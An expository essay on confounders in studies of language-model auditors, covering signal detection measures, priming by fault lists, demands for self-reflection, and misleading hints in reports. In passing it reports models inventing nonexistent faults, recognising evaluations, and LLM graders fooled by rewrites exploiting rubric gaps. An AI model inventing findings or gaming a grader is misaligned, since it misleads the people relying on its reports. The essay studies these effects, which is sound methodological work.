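# Confounders in Studies of AI Auditors: Priming, Requested Self-Reflection, Unequal Effort, and the Controls Against Them

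## What an audit study measures and how confounders enter

An AI auditor is a language model asked to find and report faults in material such as program code, a scientific paper, a company's records or another model's work. As the practice has spread, researchers have started to run experiments on the auditors, usually to find out which model or instructions work best. These experiments are easy to confound, which means that something other than the factor being tested can differ between the conditions and change the score.

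A basic audit study needs faulty material, clean material, an auditor and at least two sets of instructions, one for each arm of the experiment. Experimenters usually make the faulty material themselves so that they know where each fault is. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints from astrophysics and machine learning, some subtle (a flipped sign on a minor term) and some blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100). They also kept an untouched copy of every paper. One of their comparisons is between a one-sentence prompt requesting a referee report and a prompt with 978 lines of detailed instructions. Each fault the auditor reports is a finding, and the score comes from matching findings against the list of planted faults. Before seeing any data, the experimenter should write a rule for how close a match has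 to be.

Some studies leave out the clean material. Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and counted how many each system caught, which ranged from 30 to 71, but did not measure how often the systems objected to things that were fine. A reviewer that complained about every paragraph would have scored well. The omission matters because models that catch the same flaws can differ widely in how often they object to sound work. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 48 flawed backtests (simulated runs of a trading strategy on past prices) with a clean twin that differs in a single detail of method. Three of the four models compared caught all 48 flaws, but they flagged 0, 8 and 38 of the clean twins. In hardware review, according to *RTLReviewBench* (2026), model reviewers rarely miss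 bugs but routinely reject correct designs.

### Sensitivity and criterion

An arm therefore needs two numbers, the hit rate H (the share of faulty cases that the auditor flags) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of clean cases that it flags). Both depend on the auditor's skill at telling faulty cases from clean ones and on how readily it flags any case. Signal detection theory separates these two influences, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how.

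Suppose that every case leaves the auditor with some overall impression of faultiness, expressed as a single number. Clean cases vary in that number along a bell curve, and faulty cases vary along another bell curve further to the right. The auditor flags any case whose number lies beyond a certain line. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the line relative to the point midway between them. The formulas are

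d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z gives the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a given share of the curve to its left, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. An auditor that flags 16% of clean cases has its line one standard deviation above the centre of the clean curve. If it also flags 84% of faulty cases, the line is one standard deviation below the centre of the faulty curve. The centres are then two standard deviations apart and the line is halfway between them, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. A positive c means that the auditor needs a lot of evidence before it flags a case, and a negative c means that it needs little.

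In an invented study, auditors in one arm get a plain request to check some files, and auditors in the other get the same request plus a guide to careful auditing. With the guide, hits rise from 60% to 80%, but false alarms also rise, from 10% to 24%. Anyone who looked only at hits would call the guide a success. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a guide that raised hits by the same amount without raising false alarms.

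| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Share of flags that are right, if 10% of files are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 40% |
| With the guide | 80% | 24% | 1.55 | −0.07 | 27% |
| A guide that helped | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 47% |

The guide leaves sensitivity near 1.54 but lowers the criterion from 0.51 to −0.07, so the auditor flags more files without getting better at telling faulty ones from clean ones. Among 1,000 files, 100 of them faulty, the plain request yields 60 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, while the guide yields 80 correct and 216 wrong, and accuracy falls from 87% to 76%. The usual test set hides this because half its files are faulty, and there the guide raises accuracy from 75% to 78%. Wrong flags also harm the people who receive them. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) recounts how curl, a widely used open-source tool for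 transferring data, closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions had pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

A lower criterion can be the right choice where missing a fault would do serious harm. But an experimenter can lower the criterion by asking the auditor to be stricter, which does not make it better at telling whether a fault is present.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found something close to the invented case in real auditors. Five language models audited an assistant's recommendations, half of them wrong by construction, and the study varied how detailed an account of the assistant's own checking came attached. Where the evidence carried no label tying it to a particular option, false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one, while hits stayed at 99 to 100%. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, but sensitivity did not fall;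 it was 2.42 without the account and 2.66 with it. The criterion, c, moved from −0.94 to −1.59. Nearly all of that shift came from three open-weight models, while the two Claude Opus models hardly changed.

Models with equal accuracy can also behave in opposite ways. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same formulas to models that must decide whether to call a tool. On one benchmark, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely calls the tool even where it should, and Phi calls it on most examples, needed or not. The researchers also shifted the criterion of four models by retraining each one on a copy of itself whose internal activations they had nudged, with no significant change in sensitivity. That is decent evidence that sensitivity and criterion are separate properties inside language models,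 not just products of the formulas.

The formulas assume that the two curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes/no answers cannot test this assumption and that where it fails, d′ changes with the criterion, so a small change in d′ alongside a large change in c is weak evidence that sensitivity changed. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a corrected measure for curves of unequal width, but it needs confidence ratings instead of yes/no verdicts. The formulas also cannot be used directly when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. One fix adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to each total. With 48 pairs, this caps d′ at 4.64, the value for the backtest auditor that made no mistakes. The model that caught every flaw but flagged 38 clean twins gets 1.53.

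### Why a new prompt is rarely one change

All of this assumes that the arms differ only in the guide, which is hard to arrange with language models. In the astrophysics half of Zubeldia and colleagues' study, the 978-line prompt raised detection from 37% to 53% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 12% to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but barely changed it for GPT-5.5. The prompt came from the operating instructions of a reviewing system with separate modules for citations, mathematics, numerics and general issues, the same four kinds of error that the experimenters planted. The long prompt also calls for far more work than the one-sentence prompt. The gains may come from good advice, from the match between the modules and the planted errors, or from the extra work. This is not a flaw in a study meant to compare whole reviewers, but it means the gains don't prove that the advice was good.

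Much smaller edits can have large effects. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a buggy version of each program and asked whether it met its specification. One prompt requested only a yes or no, a second also requested an explanation, and a third requested both an explanation and a corrected program. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of correct programs under the first prompt, 59% under the second and 73% under the third. The longer prompts could barely improve its detection of buggy programs, since it already caught about 98% of them under the first prompt.

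The prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, so if GPT-4o answered in that order, the extra writing came too late to affect its verdict by leading it to imagine more problems. The request for an explanation could have affected the verdict, because it was already in the prompt. In the fullest prompt, that request includes two further steps that begin "If your answer was NO" and none for a yes. The effect did not appear in Mistral Small, which rejected fewer correct programs (31%, down from 36%) and let more buggy ones through when it had to explain.

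Gui and Toubia (2025) describe the problem more generally in a marketing paper, *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They had GPT-4o mini play a shopper and varied only the price of a product, across 40 products. They then asked the model to fill in details the prompt had left open. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher values for the price the shopper had paid last time, the price of the rival product and the number of days until the product expired. A real shopper's past purchases don't depend on the price an experimenter randomly assigns, but the model infers a simulated shopper's past from the prompt. The resulting demand curve was an upside-down U, whereas a survey of about 1,000 people gave the usual downward slope.

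Stating the missing details did not fully solve this problem. When the prompt gave the rival's price, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the rival, because mentioning that price made it stand out. Gui and Toubia attribute the problem to ambiguous prompts, which can be read as asking either what happens when someone sets the price at $5 or what is usually true when the price happens to be $5. They propose telling the model how the experiment assigns prices, which reduced prediction error for every GPT model they tried, by 1% to more than 60%.

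The argument about simulated shoppers applies to auditors only by analogy, but the analogy is close. A prompt that adds "check the currency conversions" gives no reason for the instruction. Somebody may suspect errors there, or an earlier reviewer may have missed some, and text in which people give such instructions often contains reasons like these. The remedy applies less well to auditors, because an experimenter who tells the auditor that half the files contain planted faults has given it a base rate and a reason to look for faults.

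### Demand characteristics

Psychologists have met a related difficulty with human subjects. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) describes asking acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour. They tended to reply "Why?", while those who had first agreed to take part in an experiment tended to reply "Where?" Orne argued that subjects want to be good subjects, so they work out, often without noticing, what the experimenter hopes to find, and supply it. He used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey the hypothesis to the subject. These include rumours about the study, the setting and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the scores should change.

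In one of Orne's experiments, subjects spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. Some had signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button within reach, as in studies of sensory deprivation, while ten others were told they were controls. Nobody underwent any deprivation, but 13 of 14 measures differed between the groups in the direction that the deprivation hypothesis predicts, six of them significantly at a lenient 10% level. Orne concluded that no experiment can be free of demand characteristics and that experimenters should study them and hold them constant.

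Demand characteristics can also move a criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of hypnosis, under which people sometimes recall more but also "remember" more things that never happened. Their memory may have improved, or they may just be reporting memories they are unsure of. We can tell which only by measuring sensitivity and criterion separately.

It is hard to tell whether a language model guesses what an experimenter wants, but the wording of a prompt can confound a study either way. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that mentioning gender in a prompt, or phrasing the prompt as an instruction, shifted six models' choice of pronouns away from "he" and towards "they". They note the parallel with demand characteristics but do not claim that the models know they are being tested. Wording can have this effect simply because certain wordings go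 with certain answers in the training data, so a request that sounds like a search for faults can bring out fault reports in the same way.

### Three confounders

Suppose a firm has a model check supplier invoices, and compares a new guide with a plain request to check them. The guide tells the model to watch for duplicate payments, go through every invoice three times, and finish by describing what it overlooked on the first pass. The model reports more faults with the guide. The guide's advice on reading invoices may be excellent, but the increase could also come from any of those three instructions.

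*Detection priming* means telling the auditor, openly or by implication, what it should find. Here, the guide does this by mentioning duplicate payments. If the experimenter planted duplicates, the guide reveals part of the answer, and two legitimate invoices for the same amount now look suspicious.

A *reflection demand* is an instruction to examine one's own work or conduct that makes reporting a fault the expected reply. For example, asking a model to describe what its first pass overlooked presumes that it overlooked something. A model that missed nothing may still name an omission. This is a manufactured self-finding, a fault the model reports in itself but did not commit.

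*Practice intensity* is how much auditing a condition makes the model do. It includes the number of steps and passes, the length of the output, the number of cases per call, and any earlier audits still in the model's context. If the model makes three passes with a guide and one without it, a bare request for three passes might have done as well as the whole guide.

Signal detection measures solve only part of this problem. If priming or a demand for reflection only makes the auditor more willing to flag, c will shift. But a hint about duplicates can also help the auditor tell a real duplicate from a harmless resemblance, and a third pass may find faults that the first two missed. In those cases d′ rises and the improvement is real, but the guide's advice did not cause it. To measure what the advice contributed, the firm needs a better comparison arm, such as one with the same hints, the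 same three passes, and a placebo document that matches the guide's length and tone but omits the advice.

The three names are working labels. Detection priming is related to what other researchers discuss as framing, and a reflection demand is a special case of Orne's demand characteristics. Practice intensity is closest to dose, as in a drug trial, but Chen and colleagues already use "dose" for the amount of detail in the account that an auditor reads, whereas practice intensity is the amount of auditing it does.

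## Telling the auditor which faults to look for

An experimenter can prime an auditor through the general instruction, the part of the prompt that stays the same for every case. The instruction may name types of fault, include a checklist, state that the material contains errors, or demand strictness. Any of these can raise the number of correct findings, and this can happen in three ways.

Telling the auditor which faults to look for can make it flag faults on weaker evidence. It can also make the auditor search harder for the listed faults and less hard for all others. If the wording implies that a certain fault is present, the auditor may report that fault with no basis in the material. These effects often occur together, but each on its own would change the scores differently.

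| Route | Hits on listed faults | False alarms | Hits on unlisted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Rise | Rise, mostly on borderline cases | Rise, if the hint is a general one |
| Attention | Rise | Change little | Fall |
| Invention | No real change | Rise for the named fault, even where nothing resembles it | No change |

A lax scoring rule can make an auditor that invents faults look skilled. If flagging a faulty file for any reason counts as a hit, an auditor that reports a duplicate payment in every file will score a hit on every faulty one.

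### A lower threshold

A hint about how common faults are should change the threshold of even a perfectly rational auditor. Let p be the share of cases that are faulty. In the model of two bell curves, the evidence for a fault, measured in log-odds, is d′ times the distance of the case from the midpoint between the curves. The base rate adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to that. If misses and false alarms cost the same, the auditor should flag whenever the sum is above zero, which puts its criterion at

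c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

An auditor with a d′ of 1.5 that is told 10% of the files are faulty should set c at 1.46, and it will then flag 24% of the faulty files and 1% of the clean ones. If it is told that half are faulty, it should set c at 0, and it will flag 77% of the faulty files and 23% of the clean ones. Changing the stated base rate triples the hit rate without changing sensitivity.

Language models respond to such sentences in roughly this way. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had six open-weight models judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and varied the base rate stated in the prompt. Varying it changed d′ by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, so most of the effect was on the criterion. Pretrained models shifted their criterion less than the stated odds justified, while most of the versions trained to be assistants shifted it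 more. These models were poor judges of authorship to begin with, often rating human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts, so the result may not carry over to auditors that are good at their task.

The form of the question can matter as much as a stated rate. In one study of whether models recognise tests, researchers compared several ways of asking, using 976 conversations, half from published benchmarks and half from real use. When they asked directly whether a prompt was an evaluation, four of the five models said yes for most of the real conversations as well as most of the benchmark ones. When they asked what the user's real motive was, the models mentioned testing less often, but their overall accuracy was about the same. The direct question seems to have increased both hits and false alarms. The open question was also a cue. In early trials, models took the request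 to guess a motive as a sign of a test in about a quarter of cases, so the researchers had to instruct the model that scored the answers to ignore that reason.

Telling an auditor only that faults exist may have less effect than expected. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 passages of learners' English, each with three to seven grammatical errors. One prompt asked whether the text had errors and another stated that it did. With the statement, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported about half an error more per passage, while the other four models showed no detectable change. But asking whether a text has errors already suggests that it might, so the two prompts differed little. The study also included no clean passages, so the change in the false-alarm rate cannot be calculated from its data.

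### Attention to the list

The clearest evidence that narrow instructions make models omit unlisted findings comes from medicine. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology scenarios that each contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report everything clinically significant, four models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule and nothing else, none of the four mentioned it in any scenario.

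The objection that the models were only following instructions is clearly right about the last condition, which forbade the other finding. It is less convincing for the work-up, since a radiologist who wrote up a nodule but left out a collapsed lung could not excuse the omission by saying that nobody had asked. Shin replies that instructions also make people miss things, as in the famous experiment where viewers counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. For an audit study, it hardly matters whether the model overlooked the fault or left it out, because the fault is missing from the findings either way. The difference does matter for the remedy, and Shin reports an encouraging result: adding a separate, open-ended critic in 24 of the scenarios restored every omitted finding.

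A request to work up one nodule is much narrower than an audit checklist. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a checklist, the scoring rubrics that language models use to grade texts. They had a model rewrite pieces of creative writing to exploit gaps in the rubric, and counted how often the grade rose by at least half a point. Depending on the grader, this happened for 15% to 29% of the rewritten pieces and 4% to 19% of untouched ones, a difference of about ten percentage points for each of the five graders. In role-play, where graders deducted points under precise rules, the two reasoning models still showed this weakness, but the three ordinary models did not.

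Checklists do help, because reviewers without one notice very little. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, estimate that a single reviewer of a machine-learning paper raises about 6% of the issues that a large pool of reviewers would raise. They built checklists of different lengths from past reviews and tested them on 32 criticisms from human reviewers that had been verified against the paper. A language model found 97% of these criticisms with a list of 50 broad questions, but 22% with a list of 6,000 narrow ones.

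The test counts a criticism as found if the model reports a gap under the question that covers it. A broad question might be whether the comparisons with earlier methods are adequate, while a narrow one might be about experiments on three particular datasets. Reporting a gap under a broad question can count even when the model identified a different weakness, and an auditor that reported a gap under all 50 questions would score 100%. Liu and colleagues did not count the gaps that the model reported where the paper was sound, so the recall figures don't show whether a list of questions was more useful or only easier to match.

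A shared checklist makes reviewers agree more, but it also gives them all the same bias, away from whatever it omits. The expected squared error of a committee's average score is the variance between reviewers divided by the number of reviewers, plus the square of this shared bias. In a simulation with language models as reviewers, a 100-item checklist cut a single reviewer's squared error from 0.82 to 0.21, but its advantage shrank as committees grew, and with about ten reviewers a committee without the checklist did as well as one with it. Adding reviewers reduces the variance term but not the bias. For the same reason, running a primed auditor many times will not recover faults that its list leads it to ignore.

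### Invented faults

Yang's other three prompts gave an exact number of errors, which was either the true number, two more, or two fewer. GPT and Claude models largely reported the number they were given. When the stated number rose by four, the number they reported rose by 3.3 to 3.7. The two Gemini models' counts changed by 0.2 or less, and they reported too few errors under every prompt. In one passage with four real errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt merely asked whether there were any. When the prompt stated that there were exactly six, GPT-4o reported the same error and five baseless ones, mostly nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks, and still missed the other three real errors.

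Telling an auditor how many errors to find can raise a count-based score much more than it improves the corrections. When Yang put the true number in the prompt, the agreement between reported and real counts rose by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the accuracy of the corrections rose by 0.04. A stated number can also reduce how many errors an auditor reports. GPT-5.4 reported seven errors too many when asked the plain question, but exactly two too many when the prompt gave a number that was two too high. Understating the number improved the match between reported and real errors in all six models, on a measure that gives more weight to precision than to completeness, probably because a low quota makes a model report only the errors it is surest of.

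A list of fault types can lead an auditor to invent faults even when the list doesn't say how many to expect. Li and colleagues gave judges role-play dialogues containing up to 20 known problems, each tied to its own criterion. When a judge applied all the criteria at once, it never reported more than about 15 problems, however many there were. Judging one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judge reported one or two problems even in dialogues that had none. Splitting a checklist into separate questions may therefore replace some missed faults with invented ones, perhaps because asking about a single fault makes it seem likely.

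### Both true faults, and many false ones

Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, shows how much a study can miss if it counts only the true faults found. Two models, deepseek-v4-pro and glm-5, audited logs of software agents that traded assets or called tools against written rules. In the first version of the test, every prompt contained a cue about quantity, such as a statement that exactly one step held a single defect. Also, an edit Xue made to create a harder version of a task broke a second rule that the answer key did not list, so an auditor that reported it lost points for a correct finding. On these two-fault tasks, the auditors mostly reported one of the two true faults. The cue may explain this, but every prompt had one, so the old data cannot show whether it does.

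Xue then built 100 sets of three matched tasks, with no fault, one fault and two faults, and wrote a new prompt stating that the log "may contain zero, one, or multiple defects". In one trading set, a rule caps any single holding at a weight of 0.35. The clean log respects the cap. In the one-fault log, the agent intends a weight of 0.56 and gets it approved, with no record of any limit being applied. The two-fault log is the same except that the intended weight is 0.28. This adds a second fault because another rule requires an explanation when the approved weight differs from the intended one, and the log contains none.

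| Result under the new prompt | deepseek-v4-pro | glm-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-fault tasks with both true faults reported | 78 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
| Two-fault tasks with exactly those two findings | 21 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Clean tasks with at least one finding | 98 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Share of all findings that were right | 15% | 20% |
| Tasks answered exactly right | 29 of 300 | 108 of 300 |

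deepseek-v4-pro scored far better on hits than the other auditor, but 57 of its 78 complete answers also contained extra findings, and it reported a fault in nearly every clean log. The answer key covers only faults defined by coded rules, so a few of the extra findings may have been real, but hardly enough to explain a precision of 15%. The new prompt included a sentence explicitly allowing for zero defects, yet both auditors still reported defects in clean logs. We do not know whether they would have done even worse without that sentence, because Xue did not test the prompt without it.

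This casts doubt on the most impressive effect of priming in the same work. On the older two-fault tasks, adding an instruction that named the broken rule raised the share of tasks in which the auditor reported that violation from 30% to 83% for deepseek-v4-pro and from 32% to 93% for glm-5. A general instruction to work step by step raised it to only 33% and 62%, so naming the rule had an effect beyond that of extra deliberation. But Xue did not report precision for these runs, and an auditor that often flags clean logs could get much of this gain by reporting the named violation more often in all logs.

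### When priming makes the auditor better

Priming can also improve discrimination, sometimes by a lot. The best example comes from research on whether language models can report on their own internal states. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts such as bread or fear in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by adding the matching pattern to the model's internal activations while it processed the start of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one, so the model could hardly tell the difference.

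The researchers then added a document explaining how information about earlier internal states can reach later parts of the computation, along with the abstract of a paper that reported such detection in other models. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and only to 0.8% without one. If we treat these averages as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ rises from about 0.1 to 2.2 and c falls from 2.8 to 1.3. The model therefore became more willing to say yes, but a lower threshold alone would have produced almost as many false alarms as hits. Injection barely changed its responses to factual questions with a clear yes-or-no answer, so it was not simply making the model agreeable.

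It is less clear that the explanation taught the model anything. The researchers crossed six document conditions with four descriptions of the procedure. When the prompt accurately described the injection, accuracy averaged over trials with and without an injection was 70% with the explanatory document and no higher than 57% with any other. But the best result, 84%, came from combining meaningless filler text of the same length with a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to deny having internal states, and that a persuasive document overcomes the denial while a vague question never triggers it. They did not test this. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document cut accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. So priming can reveal an ability that the model's default answer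 hides, but whether a given text will do so has to be measured for each model.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used a similar procedure on two larger models. They measured separately whether a model notices that something is wrong and whether it can say what, which audit scores often merge. Before asking whether the model detected an injected thought, they replaced its reply "Ok." with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." This raised detection by up to 11.4 percentage points in Qwen3-235B and 7.8 in Llama 3.1 405B. It raised correct naming by up to 17.7 and 9.3 points, and the gain in naming was larger than the gain in detection at every layer they tried. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

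When Qwen noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four. An auditor that notices something odd in a file may similarly explain it with a stock fault, and a list of fault types would supply the stock answers. If the scoring rule requires the right label, some of the gain from a list will come from better labels for problems the auditor would have noticed anyway. Better labels help whoever must fix the problem, but they are not better detection.

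Both studies concern anomalies inside the model rather than faults in documents, so they show only that priming can help, not how often it helps an auditor.

### Controls for priming

The comparison arm needs a neutral instruction that does not suggest how many faults there are, single out a type, or set a tone. It must still include the standard the auditor has to apply, since an auditor who doesn't know about a 0.35 cap can't report a breach of it. If the guide under test lists twelve rules and stresses two, the neutral arm should list the same twelve and stress none. Xue's wording about zero, one or multiple defects is a reasonable model. Neutral wording does not guarantee a neutral auditor, as the 98 flagged clean logs show, so the study still needs clean cases to measure the false-alarm rate, with this arm as a baseline.

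To measure how a list of faults affects attention, the experimenter also plants faults that are not on the list. Suppose the firm from the invoice example plants duplicate payments, wrong tax rates, bad currency conversions and missing approvals. One group of auditors gets a list of the first two types, a second group gets a list of the last two, and a third gets no list. Each type is then listed for one group and unlisted for another. If the auditors with lists find more of the listed faults and fewer of the unlisted ones than the group without a list, the list has shifted their attention. If they find more of both without raising more false alarms, it has made them better auditors in general. The instruction must leave auditors free to report anything, or the experiment will only measure obedience. Shin counts an omission only if the same model reports the fault under an open instruction.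 Otherwise, a fault the model could never find would look like one it missed because of the list.

To test whether naming a fault leads an auditor to invent it, the experimenter should list a type that occurs nowhere in the material, so that every finding of that type is false. For the firm, this might be payments to suppliers that have closed. The type has to be plausible, because an auditor may dismiss a silly one and still invent a likely one. The experimenter should also count how often auditors without the list report it, since the difference is the effect of naming it. A few harmless lookalikes help to distinguish invention from a lower threshold for reporting. If false reports of duplicates occur mostly on pairs of legitimate invoices for the same amount, the auditor is accepting weaker evidence, whereas if they occur on invoices with nothing similar in the file, it is making them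 up.

Making sure that a fault is absent takes care, because if a fault named to the auditor slips in by accident, correct findings will be counted as false alarms. Xue's first answer key was wrong because one edit broke two rules. For the new tasks, Xue wrote the rule checks twice, once in the program that generated the tasks and once in the program that analysed them, and kept a task only if the violations found exactly matched the intended ones.

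### If users name faults anyway

Defenders of a primed score can reply that users do name faults. A firm that has lost money to duplicate payments will tell its auditor to look for them, so the score with a list of faults predicts what the firm will get, and the score without one describes a situation that never occurs. This is a strong argument. Some tasks also fix the hint in advance. Yang mentions a competition on medical notes in which every note contained at most one error, and the organisers included this limit in their GPT-4 prompt.

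The reply works only if the test list resembles the lists that users write, which they base on past problems before they know what is in the files. An experimenter who plants four kinds of error and then tests a prompt with a module for each, as Zubeldia and colleagues did, gives the auditor a better list than any user could. In a fairer test, someone who has not seen the planted faults would write the list, and the files would include unlisted faults in realistic numbers. If users will name faults whatever guide they adopt, the prompts in both arms should name them too. The primed score is then the relevant one, and the comparison still isolates what the guide adds.

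The auditor's performance on files without the named fault also matters more in practice, because most files do not contain the fault the user is worried about. If 2% of the firm's invoices are duplicates, and telling the auditor to look for duplicates gives it a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 24%, only about 6% of its duplicate reports will be right.

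## Giving the auditor notes, reports and reputations about the case

An auditor's prompt often contains information about the case as well as general instructions. The firm that checks supplier invoices might attach a warning from its accounting software, a colleague's report or a remark that the supplier is reliable. Such hints can prime an auditor, as a list of fault types can. Because they differ from case to case, they can also help it tell faulty cases from clean ones. If the hints are mostly right, an auditor that relies on them will score better even if it reads the invoices less carefully.

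### How accurate hints hide careless auditing

Suppose the accounting software attaches a warning or an all-clear to every invoice, and 85% of these notes are right. Without notes, the auditor flags 60% of faulty invoices and 10% of clean ones. With notes, it copies the software's verdict on 70% of the invoices and audits the other 30% as before. Among faulty invoices with a warning, it therefore flags the 70% it copies and 60% of the remaining 30%, or 88% in total. The same arithmetic gives the other figures.

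| | Faulty invoices flagged | Clean invoices flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 60% | 10% |
| Right note | 88% | 3% |
| Wrong note | 18% | 73% |
| All notes together, 85% right | 78% | 14% |

If half the invoices are faulty, the notes raise accuracy from 75% to 82% and d′ from 1.53 to 1.86, even though the auditor now examines fewer than a third of the invoices. The software's verdicts alone would have been 85% accurate, so the auditor makes them less accurate. If fewer than 75% of the notes were right, the auditor would do worse with them than without them.

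An auditor may still be checking invoices even if its accuracy is low when the notes are wrong, because even an ideal auditor should give some weight to a note that is usually right. A warning that is right 85% of the time works like a stated base rate of 85%. An equally skilled auditor that examined every invoice and weighed the notes perfectly would be 88% accurate overall, but when the notes were wrong it would flag only 36% of faulty invoices and would wrongly flag 64% of clean ones.

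A better test compares faulty and clean invoices that carry the same note. Among invoices with a warning, the ideal auditor flags 97% of the faulty ones and 64% of the clean ones. Its d′ is 1.53, the same as without notes, because it still reads the invoices. The careless auditor flags 88% of the faulty ones and 73% of the clean ones, so its d′ is only 0.56.

People make similar mistakes with automated aids. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they overlook problems that a system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a way to measure the second mistake by counting how often wrong advice overturns a judgment that was correct at first. Language models also accept wrong results from their tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that agents adopted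 corrupted results more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68% of the time for web search. The agents had often answered correctly without the tool.

### Reports that name a culprit

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain in which six agents each handled one step and filed a report. A defect entered at one of the first five steps, and an auditor, a different model, had to work out which. When an agent raised an alarm, its report described the problem and proposed a step where the defect might have started.

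In 95% of episodes, the auditor named a step that at least one agent had proposed. In 59.5% of the episodes with GPT-4.1 mini agents, no agent proposed the true origin. The auditor found the origin in only 4.1% of those episodes, compared with the 20% it would get by guessing. Working from the raw documentation of the same episodes, the same auditor found it 60.3% of the time.

The reports differ from the raw documentation in many ways, so this comparison cannot identify the cause. Arslan therefore made only one change to the reports, deleting the clause "Suspected origin: step N".

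| Agents' model | Agents' proposal | Accuracy with the clause | Accuracy without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

Nobody assigned the agents to be right or wrong, and they were probably wrong more often in harder episodes, which may explain part of the gap between 4.1% and 70.5%. This doesn't affect the last column, which compares the same episodes with and without the clause. The deletion test was a follow-up, run after the study's registered hypothesis about shared responsibility in longer chains had failed, but Arslan specified two replications in advance, and both held up. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, deleting wrong proposals gained between 8.5 and 39.0 points,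 and in a simulated software-delivery chain it gained 47.7 and 61.1. The loss from deleting right proposals varied more, from 30 points with one of these newer auditors to nothing measurable in the software chain.

The net effect of deleting the clause on accuracy is the gain on wrong proposals times the share that are wrong, minus the loss on right proposals times the share that are right. With the GPT-4.1 mini figures, deletion raises overall accuracy if more than 26% of proposals are wrong. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the threshold is 25%, and its proposals were wrong in about 27% of episodes, so overall accuracy barely moved, from 63.2% to 63.5%. From this average alone, a reader would conclude that the clause didn't matter.

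The auditor also repeated false accusations. It never alleged a defect in the 7,996 clean episodes where every agent stayed silent. In clean episodes where an agent had raised a false alarm, it blamed an innocent party 34% of the time when the reports came from GPT-4.1 mini and 63% when they came from Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures come from a neutral prompt, which allowed that there might be no defect. Under an earlier prompt, which stated that there was a defect, the auditor agreed that there was one in 62% and 83% of the silent clean episodes.

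### False assurances and false alarms

A wrong hint can tell the auditor that a faulty case is fine or that a clean case is faulty, and these two errors can have very different effects. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested both with pairs of C and C++ functions, one containing a security flaw and the other its patched version. A program listed each function's risky operations and the checks that protected them. Auditors received one of six sets of notes:

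- no notes
- all the true notes
- only the true notes about operations that the patch affected
- only the true notes about other operations
- for flawed functions, a false assurance that the missing check was there
- for patched functions, a false alarm that an existing check was missing or did not work

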